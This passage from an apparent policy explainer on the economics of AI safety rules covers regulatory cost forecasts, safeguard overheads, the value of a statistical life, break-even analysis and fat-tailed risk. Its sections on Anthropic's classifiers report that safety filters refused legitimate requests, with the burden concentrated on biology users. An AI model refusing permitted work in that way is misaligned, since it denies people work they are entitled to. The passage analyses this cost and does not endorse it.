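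His main evidence is a comparison with Europe. The seven largest US technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and US start-ups received far more venture capital in 2023. He blames European regulation, including the AI Act, but the EU adopted it only in 2024, so it can't have caused a gap that already existed. Older rules, such as the EU's data protection law, may have contributed, but so may many other differences between the two economies.

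Another reply is that faster adoption doesn't always get the most from a technology. Economists disagree about this. Gan's survey of the literature cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in whose model society adopts a technology gradually while it learns about the risks, and Gans (2025), who finds that faster adoption is generally better when people learn by using a technology. Gans's finding applies better to AI if its dangers show up early, in small and reversible failures that people can learn from. Waiting is worth more if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

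In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepts much of the argument about lost benefits but still wants to slow down. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For such patients, a delayed cure comes too late. Amodei argues that progress "will still seem fast" at a slower pace, and that safety work needs time to keep up. This justifies a delay only if developers use the time well, because a developer that waits and then releases the same model has imposed the full cost of delay and prevented nothing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing after the summer's pauses.

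### The developer's four weeks

The invented developer holds back its finished model for four weeks while it fixes problems that outside auditors found. The model would have earned $50 million a week after the cost of serving customers:

4 × $50 million = $200 million

Rivals pick up $120 million of this, which leaves:

$200 million − $120 million = $80 million

The delay costs the developer $200 million but costs society only $80 million, because rivals gain the other $120 million. If rivals had gained $180 million, the social cost would be $20 million. The $80 million excludes the value customers would have received beyond the price they paid. If that value were $40 million, the social cost would rise from $80 million to $120 million.

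Both entries treat the four weeks of earnings as lost for good. This is reasonable if a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date. If the replacement is also four weeks late, the developer sells the model for the same length of time, but later. For a year of earnings at $50 million a week, discounted at 10.5% a year, a four-week postponement costs about $19 million, less than a tenth of the $200 million. The developer should not add the $7.7 million return on the money it spent building the model in either case, because the lost or postponed earnings already include it.

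## Whether cost estimates prove right

A year after its four-week delay, the hypothetical developer might find that most customers had waited and that it had lost far less than it feared. Governments can also misjudge costs, and there are two opposing claims about how their forecasts tend to be wrong. One is that the forecasts are too high, because firms find cheaper ways to comply than expected and have reason to exaggerate beforehand. The other is that costs are higher than even the firms themselves later report, because much of the burden is lost productivity that doesn't appear in any budget. Both could be true, since a forecast can overstate the visible spending, which is only part of the cost.

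### Forecasts against results

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared agencies' forecasts for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of the same rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

The later studies differed too much for a strict numerical comparison. In an earlier version with 25 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) called a forecast accurate if the later cost fell within the forecast's stated range of error or within 25% of its central figure. Counting rules this way shows how often agencies were wrong but not by how much, since a 30% error counts the same as a tenfold one.

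The result also depends on which cost is in question:

total cost = cost per unit × number of units

Suppose a regulator expects ten AI developers to buy an outside audit for $5 million each, or $50 million in total. If four of them ignore the rule, the total is $30 million. The regulator has overestimated the total cost, although it was right about the price of an audit, and the public gets six audits instead of ten.

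Industry spent far less than forecast on a 1976 American rule on coke ovens, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. In the 1999 version, agencies overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure for nine rules and underestimated it for four. For federal environmental and workplace rules, errors in the cost per unit ran about equally in both directions. So rules cost less than agencies expect partly because they achieve less.

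Innovation explains some of the rest. Officials once estimated that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers found ways to adapt and had to destroy only three. When the US government was planning to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute that most new American car air conditioners used a few years later. But Harrington and colleagues point out that industry often has years to prepare while officials argue about a rule. If the rule had taken effect at once, its cost might have been much closer to the forecast.

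The study used only the agencies' forecasts, so it doesn't test whether firms exaggerate. Some older evidence suggests that they do. A 1980 consultants' report found that EPA tended to overestimate spending on pollution equipment and that industry overestimated it by somewhat more. Before the United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide, some industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton, but the permits later sold for about $150.

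Government building projects, by contrast, usually cost more than planned. Harrington and colleagues suggest that an agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, whereas firms facing a new rule complain if the official estimate is too low. A developer's estimate for a safety programme it has proposed itself may be more like the estimate for a building project, so it could easily be too low.

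### Which rules get studied

Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version relied on market incentives such as tradable permits, and agencies overestimated the costs of seven of them. Such rules are a tiny part of all regulation, but economists like to study them, and permit prices are public. A sample of ordinary rules might therefore show less overestimation.

Later studies have been more cautious. EPA (2014) carried out four detailed case studies of its own rules and judged the evidence "insufficient to draw broad conclusions" about how it estimates costs. In several cases it had trouble separating required spending on pollution control from other investments firms made at the same time.

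Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, looked at 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, including the agency's own cases. Firms complied with ten of the rules in ways EPA had not expected. Car makers, for example, mostly changed their paints instead of installing expensive equipment to capture the fumes. The review could compare total costs with the forecast for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated two of them and got the third about right. Its estimates of unit costs were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the review reached no general conclusion about the direction of the errors. The review also warns that its sample is unrepresentative, since 11 of the 28 studies cover the sulphur dioxide programme.

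Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes a project meant to avoid this selection problem by studying whole classes of rules. The data weren't good enough for that, so its organizers chose among researchers' proposals instead. The project's 34 comparisons suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

One of its cases is EPA's renewable fuel rule, whose cost the agency greatly underestimated. EPA assumed that industry would soon produce large amounts of fuel from grasses and farm waste, but industry did not. In 2013 the price of fuel credits, an upper limit on how much the rule raised fuel prices, was as much as 1,400% above EPA's cost estimate. Regulators could make the same mistake with an AI rule that required developers to prove a model would never deceive its users, because nobody yet has a method for proving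 that.

On this evidence, a forecast of direct costs is somewhat more likely to be too high than too low if firms already have a workable way to comply. The record is too uneven to justify cutting every estimate by a fixed percentage.

### Costs that surveys miss

From 1973 to 1994, the US Census Bureau surveyed factories about their spending on pollution control. It asked for the cost of equipment, labour, materials and energy, compared with what the factory would have spent without environmental rules. The cost of a chimney filter is easy to report because the filter has an invoice and no other purpose. But if a steel mill installs a new furnace that pollutes less and also uses less fuel, the expense is a joint cost, and the manager may report none of it as environmental.

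Other costs don't appear on an invoice. A rule may stop a mill from switching quickly between products, take up its managers' time, or use money that would have gone into better machines. If the rule is stricter for new plants than for existing ones, the owner may keep an inefficient old plant running longer. The survey can also miss savings, such as the value of chemicals a factory recovers from its waste, or repairs it makes while production is stopped for an environmental upgrade.

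*Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation* (Joshi, Krishnan and Lave) estimates the missing costs using data from 55 steel mills. Each extra dollar of visible environmental cost was associated with a $10–11 increase in total cost, so $9–10 was hidden in other accounts. If the same ratio held for AI safety, a developer's safety budget would show a tenth or less of the true cost.

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, found no such hidden costs. They used two methods to estimate how total cost changes with reported environmental spending. One pools the data, so most of the variation comes from differences between plants, and the other follows each plant over time. The table shows the increase in total cost for each extra dollar of reported spending.

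| Industry | Pooled data | Each plant over time |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | $0.92 | $0.38 |
| Plastics | $0.87 | $1.38 |
| Oil refining | $2.56 | $1.59 |
| Steel | $2.98 | $0.93 |
| Weighted average | $1.57 | $0.73 |

The answer for steel depends largely on the method. An old, badly run mill may spend a lot on pollution control and also have high costs for everything else. Pooled data make it look as if the pollution control caused the high costs. Following each mill over time removes the effect of lasting differences between mills, such as location, which is why Morgenstern and colleagues prefer this method.

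A second difference lies in the form of the equation. Morgenstern and colleagues criticise a 1997 steel study, also led by Joshi, which found an increase of $7–12 for each reported dollar. It assumed that a 1% rise in environmental spending always raises total cost by the same percentage, α. The cost of one extra dollar is then:

α × total cost / environmental spending

The study estimates α at 0.3, meaning that total cost rises 0.3% for each 1% rise in environmental spending. With that estimate, a mill whose environmental spending is 3% of its total cost would face $10 of extra cost per dollar of that spending, and a mill where it is 1% would face $30. If α were 0.3% instead, the formula would give hardly any effect at a typical mill. The formula gives the highest hidden costs per dollar to the mills that regulation affects least, which is hard to believe. Morgenstern and colleagues instead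 estimate the effect of each dollar directly.

Their criticism concerns the 1997 study, so it doesn't settle whether the later estimate of $10–11 has the same faults. Their own method, which follows each mill over time, also has weaknesses. If a rule makes a mill permanently less efficient, the method can treat the loss as a fixed feature of the mill instead of an effect of the rule. The estimates are also imprecise. For steel, the 95% interval runs from about $0.01 to $1.85 per reported dollar, which is far below $10 but leaves room for hidden costs almost as large as the reported ones. For semiconductors, the industry in the sample whose pace of change is most like AI's, the estimate was an implausible $17, and they suspect their model doesn't fit that industry.

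A tenfold hidden cost is therefore a poor default for AI. Comparing developers with one another would also repeat the problem with the pooled data, because the companies that spend most on safety may have high costs for other reasons, such as larger models. A better option, which steel mills did not have, is for a developer to switch a safeguard on for a random half of its users and compare how much the two halves use the model.

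### Errors in paperwork estimates

Even the hours firms spend on forms, the simplest cost to define, are hard to forecast. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork. According to Rinehart, 76 of them did not convert the hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours, or more than $600 million at an assumed $50 an hour. Agencies often relied on an analyst's judgement, and their internal reviews missed serious mistakes.

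To see whether language models could do better, Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in 2025 to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with three proposed rules: California's on risk assessments and on automated decisions, and the Commerce Department's on reporting by AI developers.

| Hours per firm | Officials | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
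| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department reports, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 and 380 |

He concluded that officials systematically underestimated the burden. Most of the models' figures are higher than the official ones, especially for later years, but ChatGPT's first-year figures for automated decisions and the Commerce Department's reports are mostly lower. The official figure of 333 hours also assumes fifteen companies. With ten, it would be 500 hours, well above Grok's 380.

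Agreement among the models would be weak evidence in any case. They learned from much of the same text, which probably includes many complaints about red tape and advertisements for compliance services, and all three got the same role to play. If their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, n estimates are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Asking more models can't remove an error they all share. Three models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent models, so the second and third add very little.

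His dollar totals overstate the gap. Using Claude's and Grok's hours, he reports a ten-year cost of $47–74 billion for risk assessments, but this contains the same tenfold error as his other totals. The same hours, wages and 2% discount rate give $4.8–7.5 billion if every covered business has to comply. That is still about six times the cost calculated from the official hours on the same assumption.

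A fairer test would use rules for which someone later measured the actual hours, and models that were not trained on the results. Until someone runs that test, the models are more useful for listing tasks an official may have forgotten than for estimating how long those tasks take.

### Safeguards that became cheaper

AI offers an example of the first claim, that early estimates are too high. In early 2025 Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model. In January 2026 Anthropic put the overhead of a new version at about 1%, so a forecast that treated the first figure as permanent would have been more than twenty times too high.

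Much of the saving came from checking in two stages. A very cheap test reads every conversation, using signals that the model has already computed, and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. If the cheap test adds 0.5%, the expensive one adds 25%, and 2% of conversations need both, the average overhead is:

0.5% + 2% × 25% = 1%

The comparison is imperfect because the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model. These filters also cover only a narrow range of dangers. OpenAI's newer monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, close to the initial overhead of Anthropic's filters. Each safeguard can become much cheaper while a developer's total spending on safeguards stays high, because more capable models need new ones. Methods that reduce the alignment tax have the same limitation if later models need more safety training.

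### When AI does the compliance work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, predicts that AI will reduce many of these costs further. AI agents could test other models for weaknesses, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law, write the required reports and answer regulators' questions. An analyst who ignored this would overestimate the cost of any rule that takes effect several years from now.

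The paper acknowledges that AI agents can't guard a data centre or replace people where a rule requires human testers. They also can't shorten a fixed delay. If a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, the wait costs the same however quickly AI agents complete the forms.

For a large developer, these exceptions matter more than the savings on paperwork. If AI did 80% of the invented developer's $1.9 million of paperwork for almost nothing, the company would save $1.5 million a year, less than 1% of what it spends on monitoring. A start-up with the same paperwork would save much more relative to its size.

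The paper's most original proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Its example is a law against exporting the weights of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to create a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test can identify such models. The test would have to:

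- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- cost no more than $10,000 per model
- be available to every affected firm on fair terms
- produce a summary that a person can check.

The numbers are placeholders for legislators to adjust. Such a clause limits the cost for small firms as well as large ones, which a threshold based on computing power doesn't do directly. It also gives companies a reason to build the test, because they know the law will create customers for it.

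Models able to help make a pathogen could be developed before the test is. The paper acknowledges this risk and says the choice depends on whether legislators worry more about regulating too early or too late. The accuracy requirement could delay the law for a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on 299 models known to be dangerous without missing one. Nobody has 299 such models, and establishing that even one model is dangerous takes the expensive human trials that the test is supposed to replace. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but then the 1% limit would provide little assurance. Setting a date by which the law takes effect even if no test has met the requirement would limit the risk of regulating too late.

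### Harder tests and refused customers

The second claim, that the visible costs are too low, also has some support in AI. Better models make old evaluations cheaper but also make harder ones necessary, so a falling price can mislead. Suppose that each year AI halves the cost of an hour of testing, but tests must become ten times longer to keep up with the models. Spending on tests then rises fivefold a year. A forecast based on the price of today's test would be far too low, even if it correctly predicted the fall in hourly cost.

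The cost of safety work inside a company can also be hidden in other budgets, like the cost of the steel mill's new furnace. If stricter rules on access to a model's weights make 1,000 researchers 1% slower, the company loses 20,000 hours a year. At $150 an hour plus 25% for overhead, that is $3.75 million, which appears in the accounts as ordinary research salaries. The same rules also bring hidden savings, because they make it harder for a rival to steal the model.

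Refusals of legitimate requests are probably the clearest hidden cost, because the developer records no expense when a customer gives up. Anthropic's first classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real use. The company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the 2026 version, so this cost fell along with the compute required.

But an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If the 2% of users who work in fields such as biology had made 2% of the requests and received all the extra refusals in the first version, those refusals would have blocked 19% of their requests. Some of these users would probably have stopped using the model, and a count of refused messages would miss the harmless messages they no longer sent.

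### The developer's refused requests

The invented developer's model earns $50 million a week after the cost of serving customers, or $2,600 million a year. Its filters refuse 0.2% of legitimate requests, and the company assumes that it loses the same share of its earnings:

0.2% × $2,600 million = $5.2 million a year

This adds about $5 million a year to the costs in its account. The earlier estimate of $10 million for lost capability excludes these refusals because it comes from comparing two versions of the model without filters. If customers who bring in 1% of earnings leave because of the refusals, the loss is $26 million. Part of either figure is a transfer to rivals.

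The forecast for monitoring could be wrong by much more. The company expects monitoring to cost $200 million a year, assuming an overhead of 20%. If the overhead fell to 1%, as it did for Anthropic's filters, the cost would be $10 million. If the overhead stayed at 20% but the company had to monitor all of its serving compute, the cost would be $400 million.

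## Putting a value on the harm avoided

The invented developer's monitoring might cost $10 million a year or $400 million, but whether it is worth either amount depends on the harm it prevents. Assessments value that benefit as:

benefit = size of the harm × reduction in its probability

If a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%, its benefit is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. When people could die, the analyst must also put a money value on deaths. US agencies do this routinely, though some critics reject it on moral grounds.

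### The value of a statistical life

Agencies start from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives the example of people who would pay $90, and no more, to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If 100,000 people each paid this, they would spend $9 million and could expect one fewer death among them:

value of a statistical life = $90 / (1/100,000) = $9 million

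It is a price for many small risks added together, not the sum for which anyone would agree to die.

Much of the evidence comes from wages, because workers in dangerous jobs tend to earn more than similar workers in safe ones. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews US rules, calls such job choices "extremely noisy". A car worker may not know how dangerous the factory is, and people choose jobs for many other reasons.

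The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million in its latest update, which took effect in March 2026. The department raises the value each year with prices and real incomes, and it was $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $142 to each person.

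Agencies have disagreed about how to value children's lives, which could matter for chatbots that teenagers use. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a value for minors that was twice the adult one, up to about $26 million. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told it there was "no sound rationale" for the approach.

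A high value of life can also raise the cost of safety work. If the developer's new model would save 1,000 lives a year in hospitals, a four-week delay would mean about 77 fewer lives saved, a loss valued at $1.1 billion. The $80 million that the developer counts for the delay doesn't include this loss.

### Harms with a record and harms without one

For ordinary harms, an analyst may have data. Suppose incident reports link a medical chatbot to ten deaths a year, and a trial finds that a filter would prevent three of them. At $14.2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is about $43 million a year. The estimate is uncertain because reports miss some cases and some patients would have got equally bad advice elsewhere. But more data would improve it, and incident-reporting laws like California's SB 53 may help provide some.

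Harms short of death are harder to price, even when they are common. For example, what people would pay to avoid fake sexual images of themselves cannot be estimated from wage data. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber, 2014) describes a US analysis that valued preventing the rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. Farber points out that this implies someone would accept an extra 1 in 100 chance of rape each year for about $4,000 more in pay, and he sees no particular reason to trust that.

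For catastrophes, there is no record at all. AI has never caused a trillion-dollar disaster, but a few quiet years are very weak evidence that it won't. After n years without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on its yearly probability is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After four years without a disaster, the upper limit on the annual probability of one is 53%. To show that the probability is below 1 in 3,000 a year, we would need about 9,000 years without a disaster, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

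Economists call a problem one of risk when they can state the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and one of uncertainty when they can list the outcomes but can't say how likely they are. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* suggests that some problems raised by AI may involve uncertainty in this sense.

### Break-even analysis

Officials who can't estimate a benefit can still calculate how large it would have to be to match a rule's costs. Circular A-4 recommends this "break-even" analysis when effects without a money value are likely to be important.

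In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars. It expected costs of $546–620 million but could put a value on only $265–396 million of benefits. For the rule to break even, the benefits it couldn't value, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. The department decided that these benefits justified the rule, though Sunstein notes that it didn't do a formal break-even analysis.

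He thinks the method works best when officials can put a lower or upper bound on the missing benefit. If they can't, they can compare it with something that already has a value. A $200 million rule that modestly improves 20 small lakes costs $10 million a lake, which is hard to defend. If it improves 200,000 lakes and rivers, the cost is $1,000 each. When officials have neither a bound nor a comparison, they can at least state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost.

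For a catastrophe, the missing number is usually the change in probability:

break-even reduction = cost / size of the harm

### The developer's break-even reduction

The invented developer's entries for paperwork, fine-tuning, the testing platform, lost capability, evaluations, monitoring and delay add up to:

$1.9 + $20 + $4 + $10 + $15 + $200 + $80 million ≈ $331 million

This omits the $5 million for refused requests, part of which is a transfer to rivals. Including it would hardly change the results.

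| Size of the harm | Break-even reduction in its probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3.3 percentage points | 1 in 30 |
| $1 trillion | 0.033 percentage points | 1 in 3,000 |
| $10 trillion | 0.0033 percentage points | 1 in 30,000 |

The account covers one model and one year of serving it, so the reduction in risk has to come from that model in that year. For a $1 trillion harm, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.967% would be enough to cover the cost. But if the probability started at 1 in 10,000, even removing the risk completely would not recover the cost.

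The size of the harm matters far more than any remaining uncertainty about costs. If monitoring cost $10 million instead of $200 million, the break-even reduction for a $1 trillion harm would fall from 0.033 to 0.014 percentage points, and if it cost $400 million, the reduction would rise to 0.053. The timing of the harm has an effect of similar size. If the $1 trillion loss came ten years from now, the developer would need a reduction of 0.040 percentage points at a 2% discount rate and 0.065 at 7%.

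### Does the measure work?

A reduction of 1 in 3,000 may sound easy to achieve, but that does not show the spending is worthwhile. The break-even calculation does not account for what the money buys, so the result would be the same if the developer spent the $331 million on measures that did nothing to reduce the risk.

The test also lets too many measures pass. If the total risk of a $1 trillion disaster is 1%, about thirty packages like the developer's, each credited with just enough risk reduction to break even, would account for the whole 1%, leaving no risk for another package to reduce. An analyst should therefore check that the reductions credited to different measures don't add up to more than the total risk. She should also test each measure separately, since a useful $20 million programme can make a useless $200 million one look worthwhile when the two are assessed together.

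To find out whether a measure achieves its break-even reduction, it helps to split the effect into steps. For a filter against misuse:

reduction = chance of an attack that needs a model's help × share the filter stops × share of those attackers with no other route

Suppose the first number is 0.2%, the filter stops 90% of attackers, and half of those it stops have no alternative. The reduction is then 0.09 percentage points, well above the 0.033 the developer needs to break even on a $1 trillion harm. If nine in ten of the blocked attackers can use another company's model, the reduction falls to 0.018 and the spending no longer breaks even, even though the filter still stops 90% of attackers.

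Developers mostly have evidence about the filter. They can hire people to attack it and check how it does against methods its designers didn't anticipate. The share of attackers with another route depends on what other models can do, which evaluators can test. The first number rests almost entirely on expert judgement, which can be badly wrong. Farber lists disasters whose likelihood agencies failed to appreciate, including massive blowouts on deep-water oil rigs and reactor meltdowns after a tsunami.

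He also warns against comparing the break-even point only with the most likely outcome. Say an analyst thinks that a measure probably reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000, but sees a 10% chance that it reduces it by 1 in 100. The most likely reduction is too small to break even against a $1 trillion harm. But the average is:

90% × 0.01% + 10% × 1% = 0.109%

This is more than three times the required 0.033%, but the result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, so that figure most needs evidence.

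### Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out how much a whole country should spend. He compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the GDP per person of $85,000.

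In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. With spending x, the probability of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy. At that point:

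s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is about 180 years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). With a low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Jones's main scenario assumes that spending is more effective. The risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The scenario covers a ten-year period and gives no weight to future generations.

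| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities that the spending is worthwhile.

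#### A problem with the units

The main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000, but the resulting drop in risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best level of spending is zero in the main scenario and in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%.

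Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. The model multiplies the risk by the value of life, so a risk ten times larger offsets a cost ten times larger. Optimal spending in the corrected model is therefore 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates should still favour spending far more than the world does now. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, optimal spending falls to zero when the risk is below about 2.4%.

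#### The assumed effectiveness

Jones assumed a value for the effectiveness of spending rather than measuring it, and makes this clear by trying a wide range of values. Gan's modelled cuts in the probability of catastrophe also rest on assumed risks and effectiveness. Nobody knows how spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would change the risk from AI, and a curve drawn for sums of that size is a poor guide to a company's budget. For the developer's $331 million, the main scenario gives a risk reduction of about 1 in 25 million. The first few hundred million dollars, spent on the most obvious weaknesses of a dangerous model, could easily reduce the risk by much more.

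A high value of life doesn't always favour caution, either. In slides from later the same year, Jones (2025) considers how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. If AI only made them richer, fairly cautious people would accept a risk of 2% or less, since they already have most of what money can buy. If it also halved death rates, even very cautious people would accept about 25%, because each would otherwise face a high risk of dying from something else.

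### When the worst cases dominate

The developer's table treats each harm separately, but a model could cause harms of many sizes. Suppose each tenfold increase in size makes a harm ten times less likely, starting with a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 billion. Then the chance of losing $100 billion is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of losing $1 trillion is 1 in 10,000. Each size adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. If each tenfold increase made a harm only five times less likely, each size would add twice as much as the one before.

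Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that under such a distribution, the expected loss can have no limit at all. His argument has five premises:

1. Society should judge a policy by its expected effect on welfare, weighting each outcome by its probability.
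2. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. With a typical value of 2 for risk aversion, it is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their consumption and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99%.
3. Nobody knows how widely the outcomes could vary, so analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data.
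4. They have no prior knowledge that rules out a very large spread.
5. Nothing sets a limit to how bad the damage could be.

The third and fourth premises produce the fat tail. If analysts knew the spread, outcomes might follow a bell curve, and the probability of more extreme outcomes would quickly become negligible. But analysts have to allow for the chance that the true spread is much larger than it looks, which makes extreme outcomes more likely.

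Weitzman applies the fat tail to the number of times consumption shrinks by a given factor. Suppose that doubling this number makes an outcome 1,000 times less likely. Losing 99.9% of consumption means dividing it by ten three times, and losing 99.9999% means dividing it by ten six times. The second outcome is 1,000 times less likely, but by the second premise an extra dollar is worth a million times more in it. It therefore adds more to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, and there is always a worse outcome that adds even more. That expected value is infinite, so society should apparently give up almost anything to secure the extra dollar. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

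Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem, but he doesn't take the infinity literally. He sets a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. This makes the expected loss finite, but the loss still depends heavily on a value that nobody knows. Ignoring the most extreme outcomes has the same weakness, because the answer depends on where the analyst cuts them off.

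#### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues against the second premise using the example of an asteroid. If losing everything is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the odds of it hitting the Earth are 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat losing everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

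He also doubts that we know as little as the fourth and fifth premises require. For the climate, 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice suggest that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has an upper limit, though a frighteningly high one of about 12°C.

Then he measures how fat the tail of economic disasters has been, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its old level shrinks in proportion to c^a, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite as long as a is larger than risk aversion. For declines of more than 15%, he estimates a at 4.2. The theorem would then apply only if risk aversion were about 4 or more, which he considers higher than people normally show.

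This evidence is weaker for the worst outcomes. For declines of more than 70%, his estimate of a is only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which is too close to the typical risk aversion of 2 to tell which is larger. The data also describe countries that could trade with the rest of the world and get help from it, which might not be possible after a global catastrophe.

His most useful point for a safety budget is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include any policy. Even terrible outcomes shouldn't affect the choice between policies if nothing can prevent them. An enormous expected loss from AI therefore justifies the developer's monitoring only if the monitoring reduces that loss.

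Later evidence on whether the dismal theorem applies to climate change is mixed. Anthoff's *Testing the Dismal Theorem* looked for fat tails in three widely used models of climate costs. Two didn't support the theorem, but the third did at low discount rates. Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

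For AI, nothing limits the estimates the way the ice does, although Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that call for attention to tails. The value of a statistical life sets a limit of a kind. The deaths of all 340 million Americans, at $14.2 million each, would be a loss of about $4,800 trillion, and the developer's break-even reduction would be 1 in 15 million. But that sum is more than 160 years of US GDP, and it takes a value based on people's choices about tiny individual risks and applies it to a loss far beyond anything those choices involved. An assessment should show its results with and without the most extreme outcomes, so readers can see how much the results depend on them.

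### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Jones argues that the danger to people alive today is enough to justify large spending, which would avoid the dispute over whether people who may never exist should count. With the full ten years of cost included, that argument no longer holds for a risk of 1%. The best level of spending is zero if only living people count, and about 5% of GDP if an equal number of future people count too. At a risk of 10%, the danger to living people is enough to justify large spending.

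When future lives do count, their value depends largely on the discount rate. Preventing a death 200 years from now, valued at today's $14.2 million, has a present value of about $270,000 at 2%, $38,000 at 3% and $19 at 7%. But the value of a statistical life rises with income. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the value grows in proportion, this exactly cancels a 2% discount rate, so a death in 200 years counts as much as one today.

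### Trust and adoption

Safety work can bring benefits besides preventing disasters, much as rear-view cameras make parking easier. For example, a hospital may be willing to use a model only after outside experts have tested it, and its patients may then get better care.

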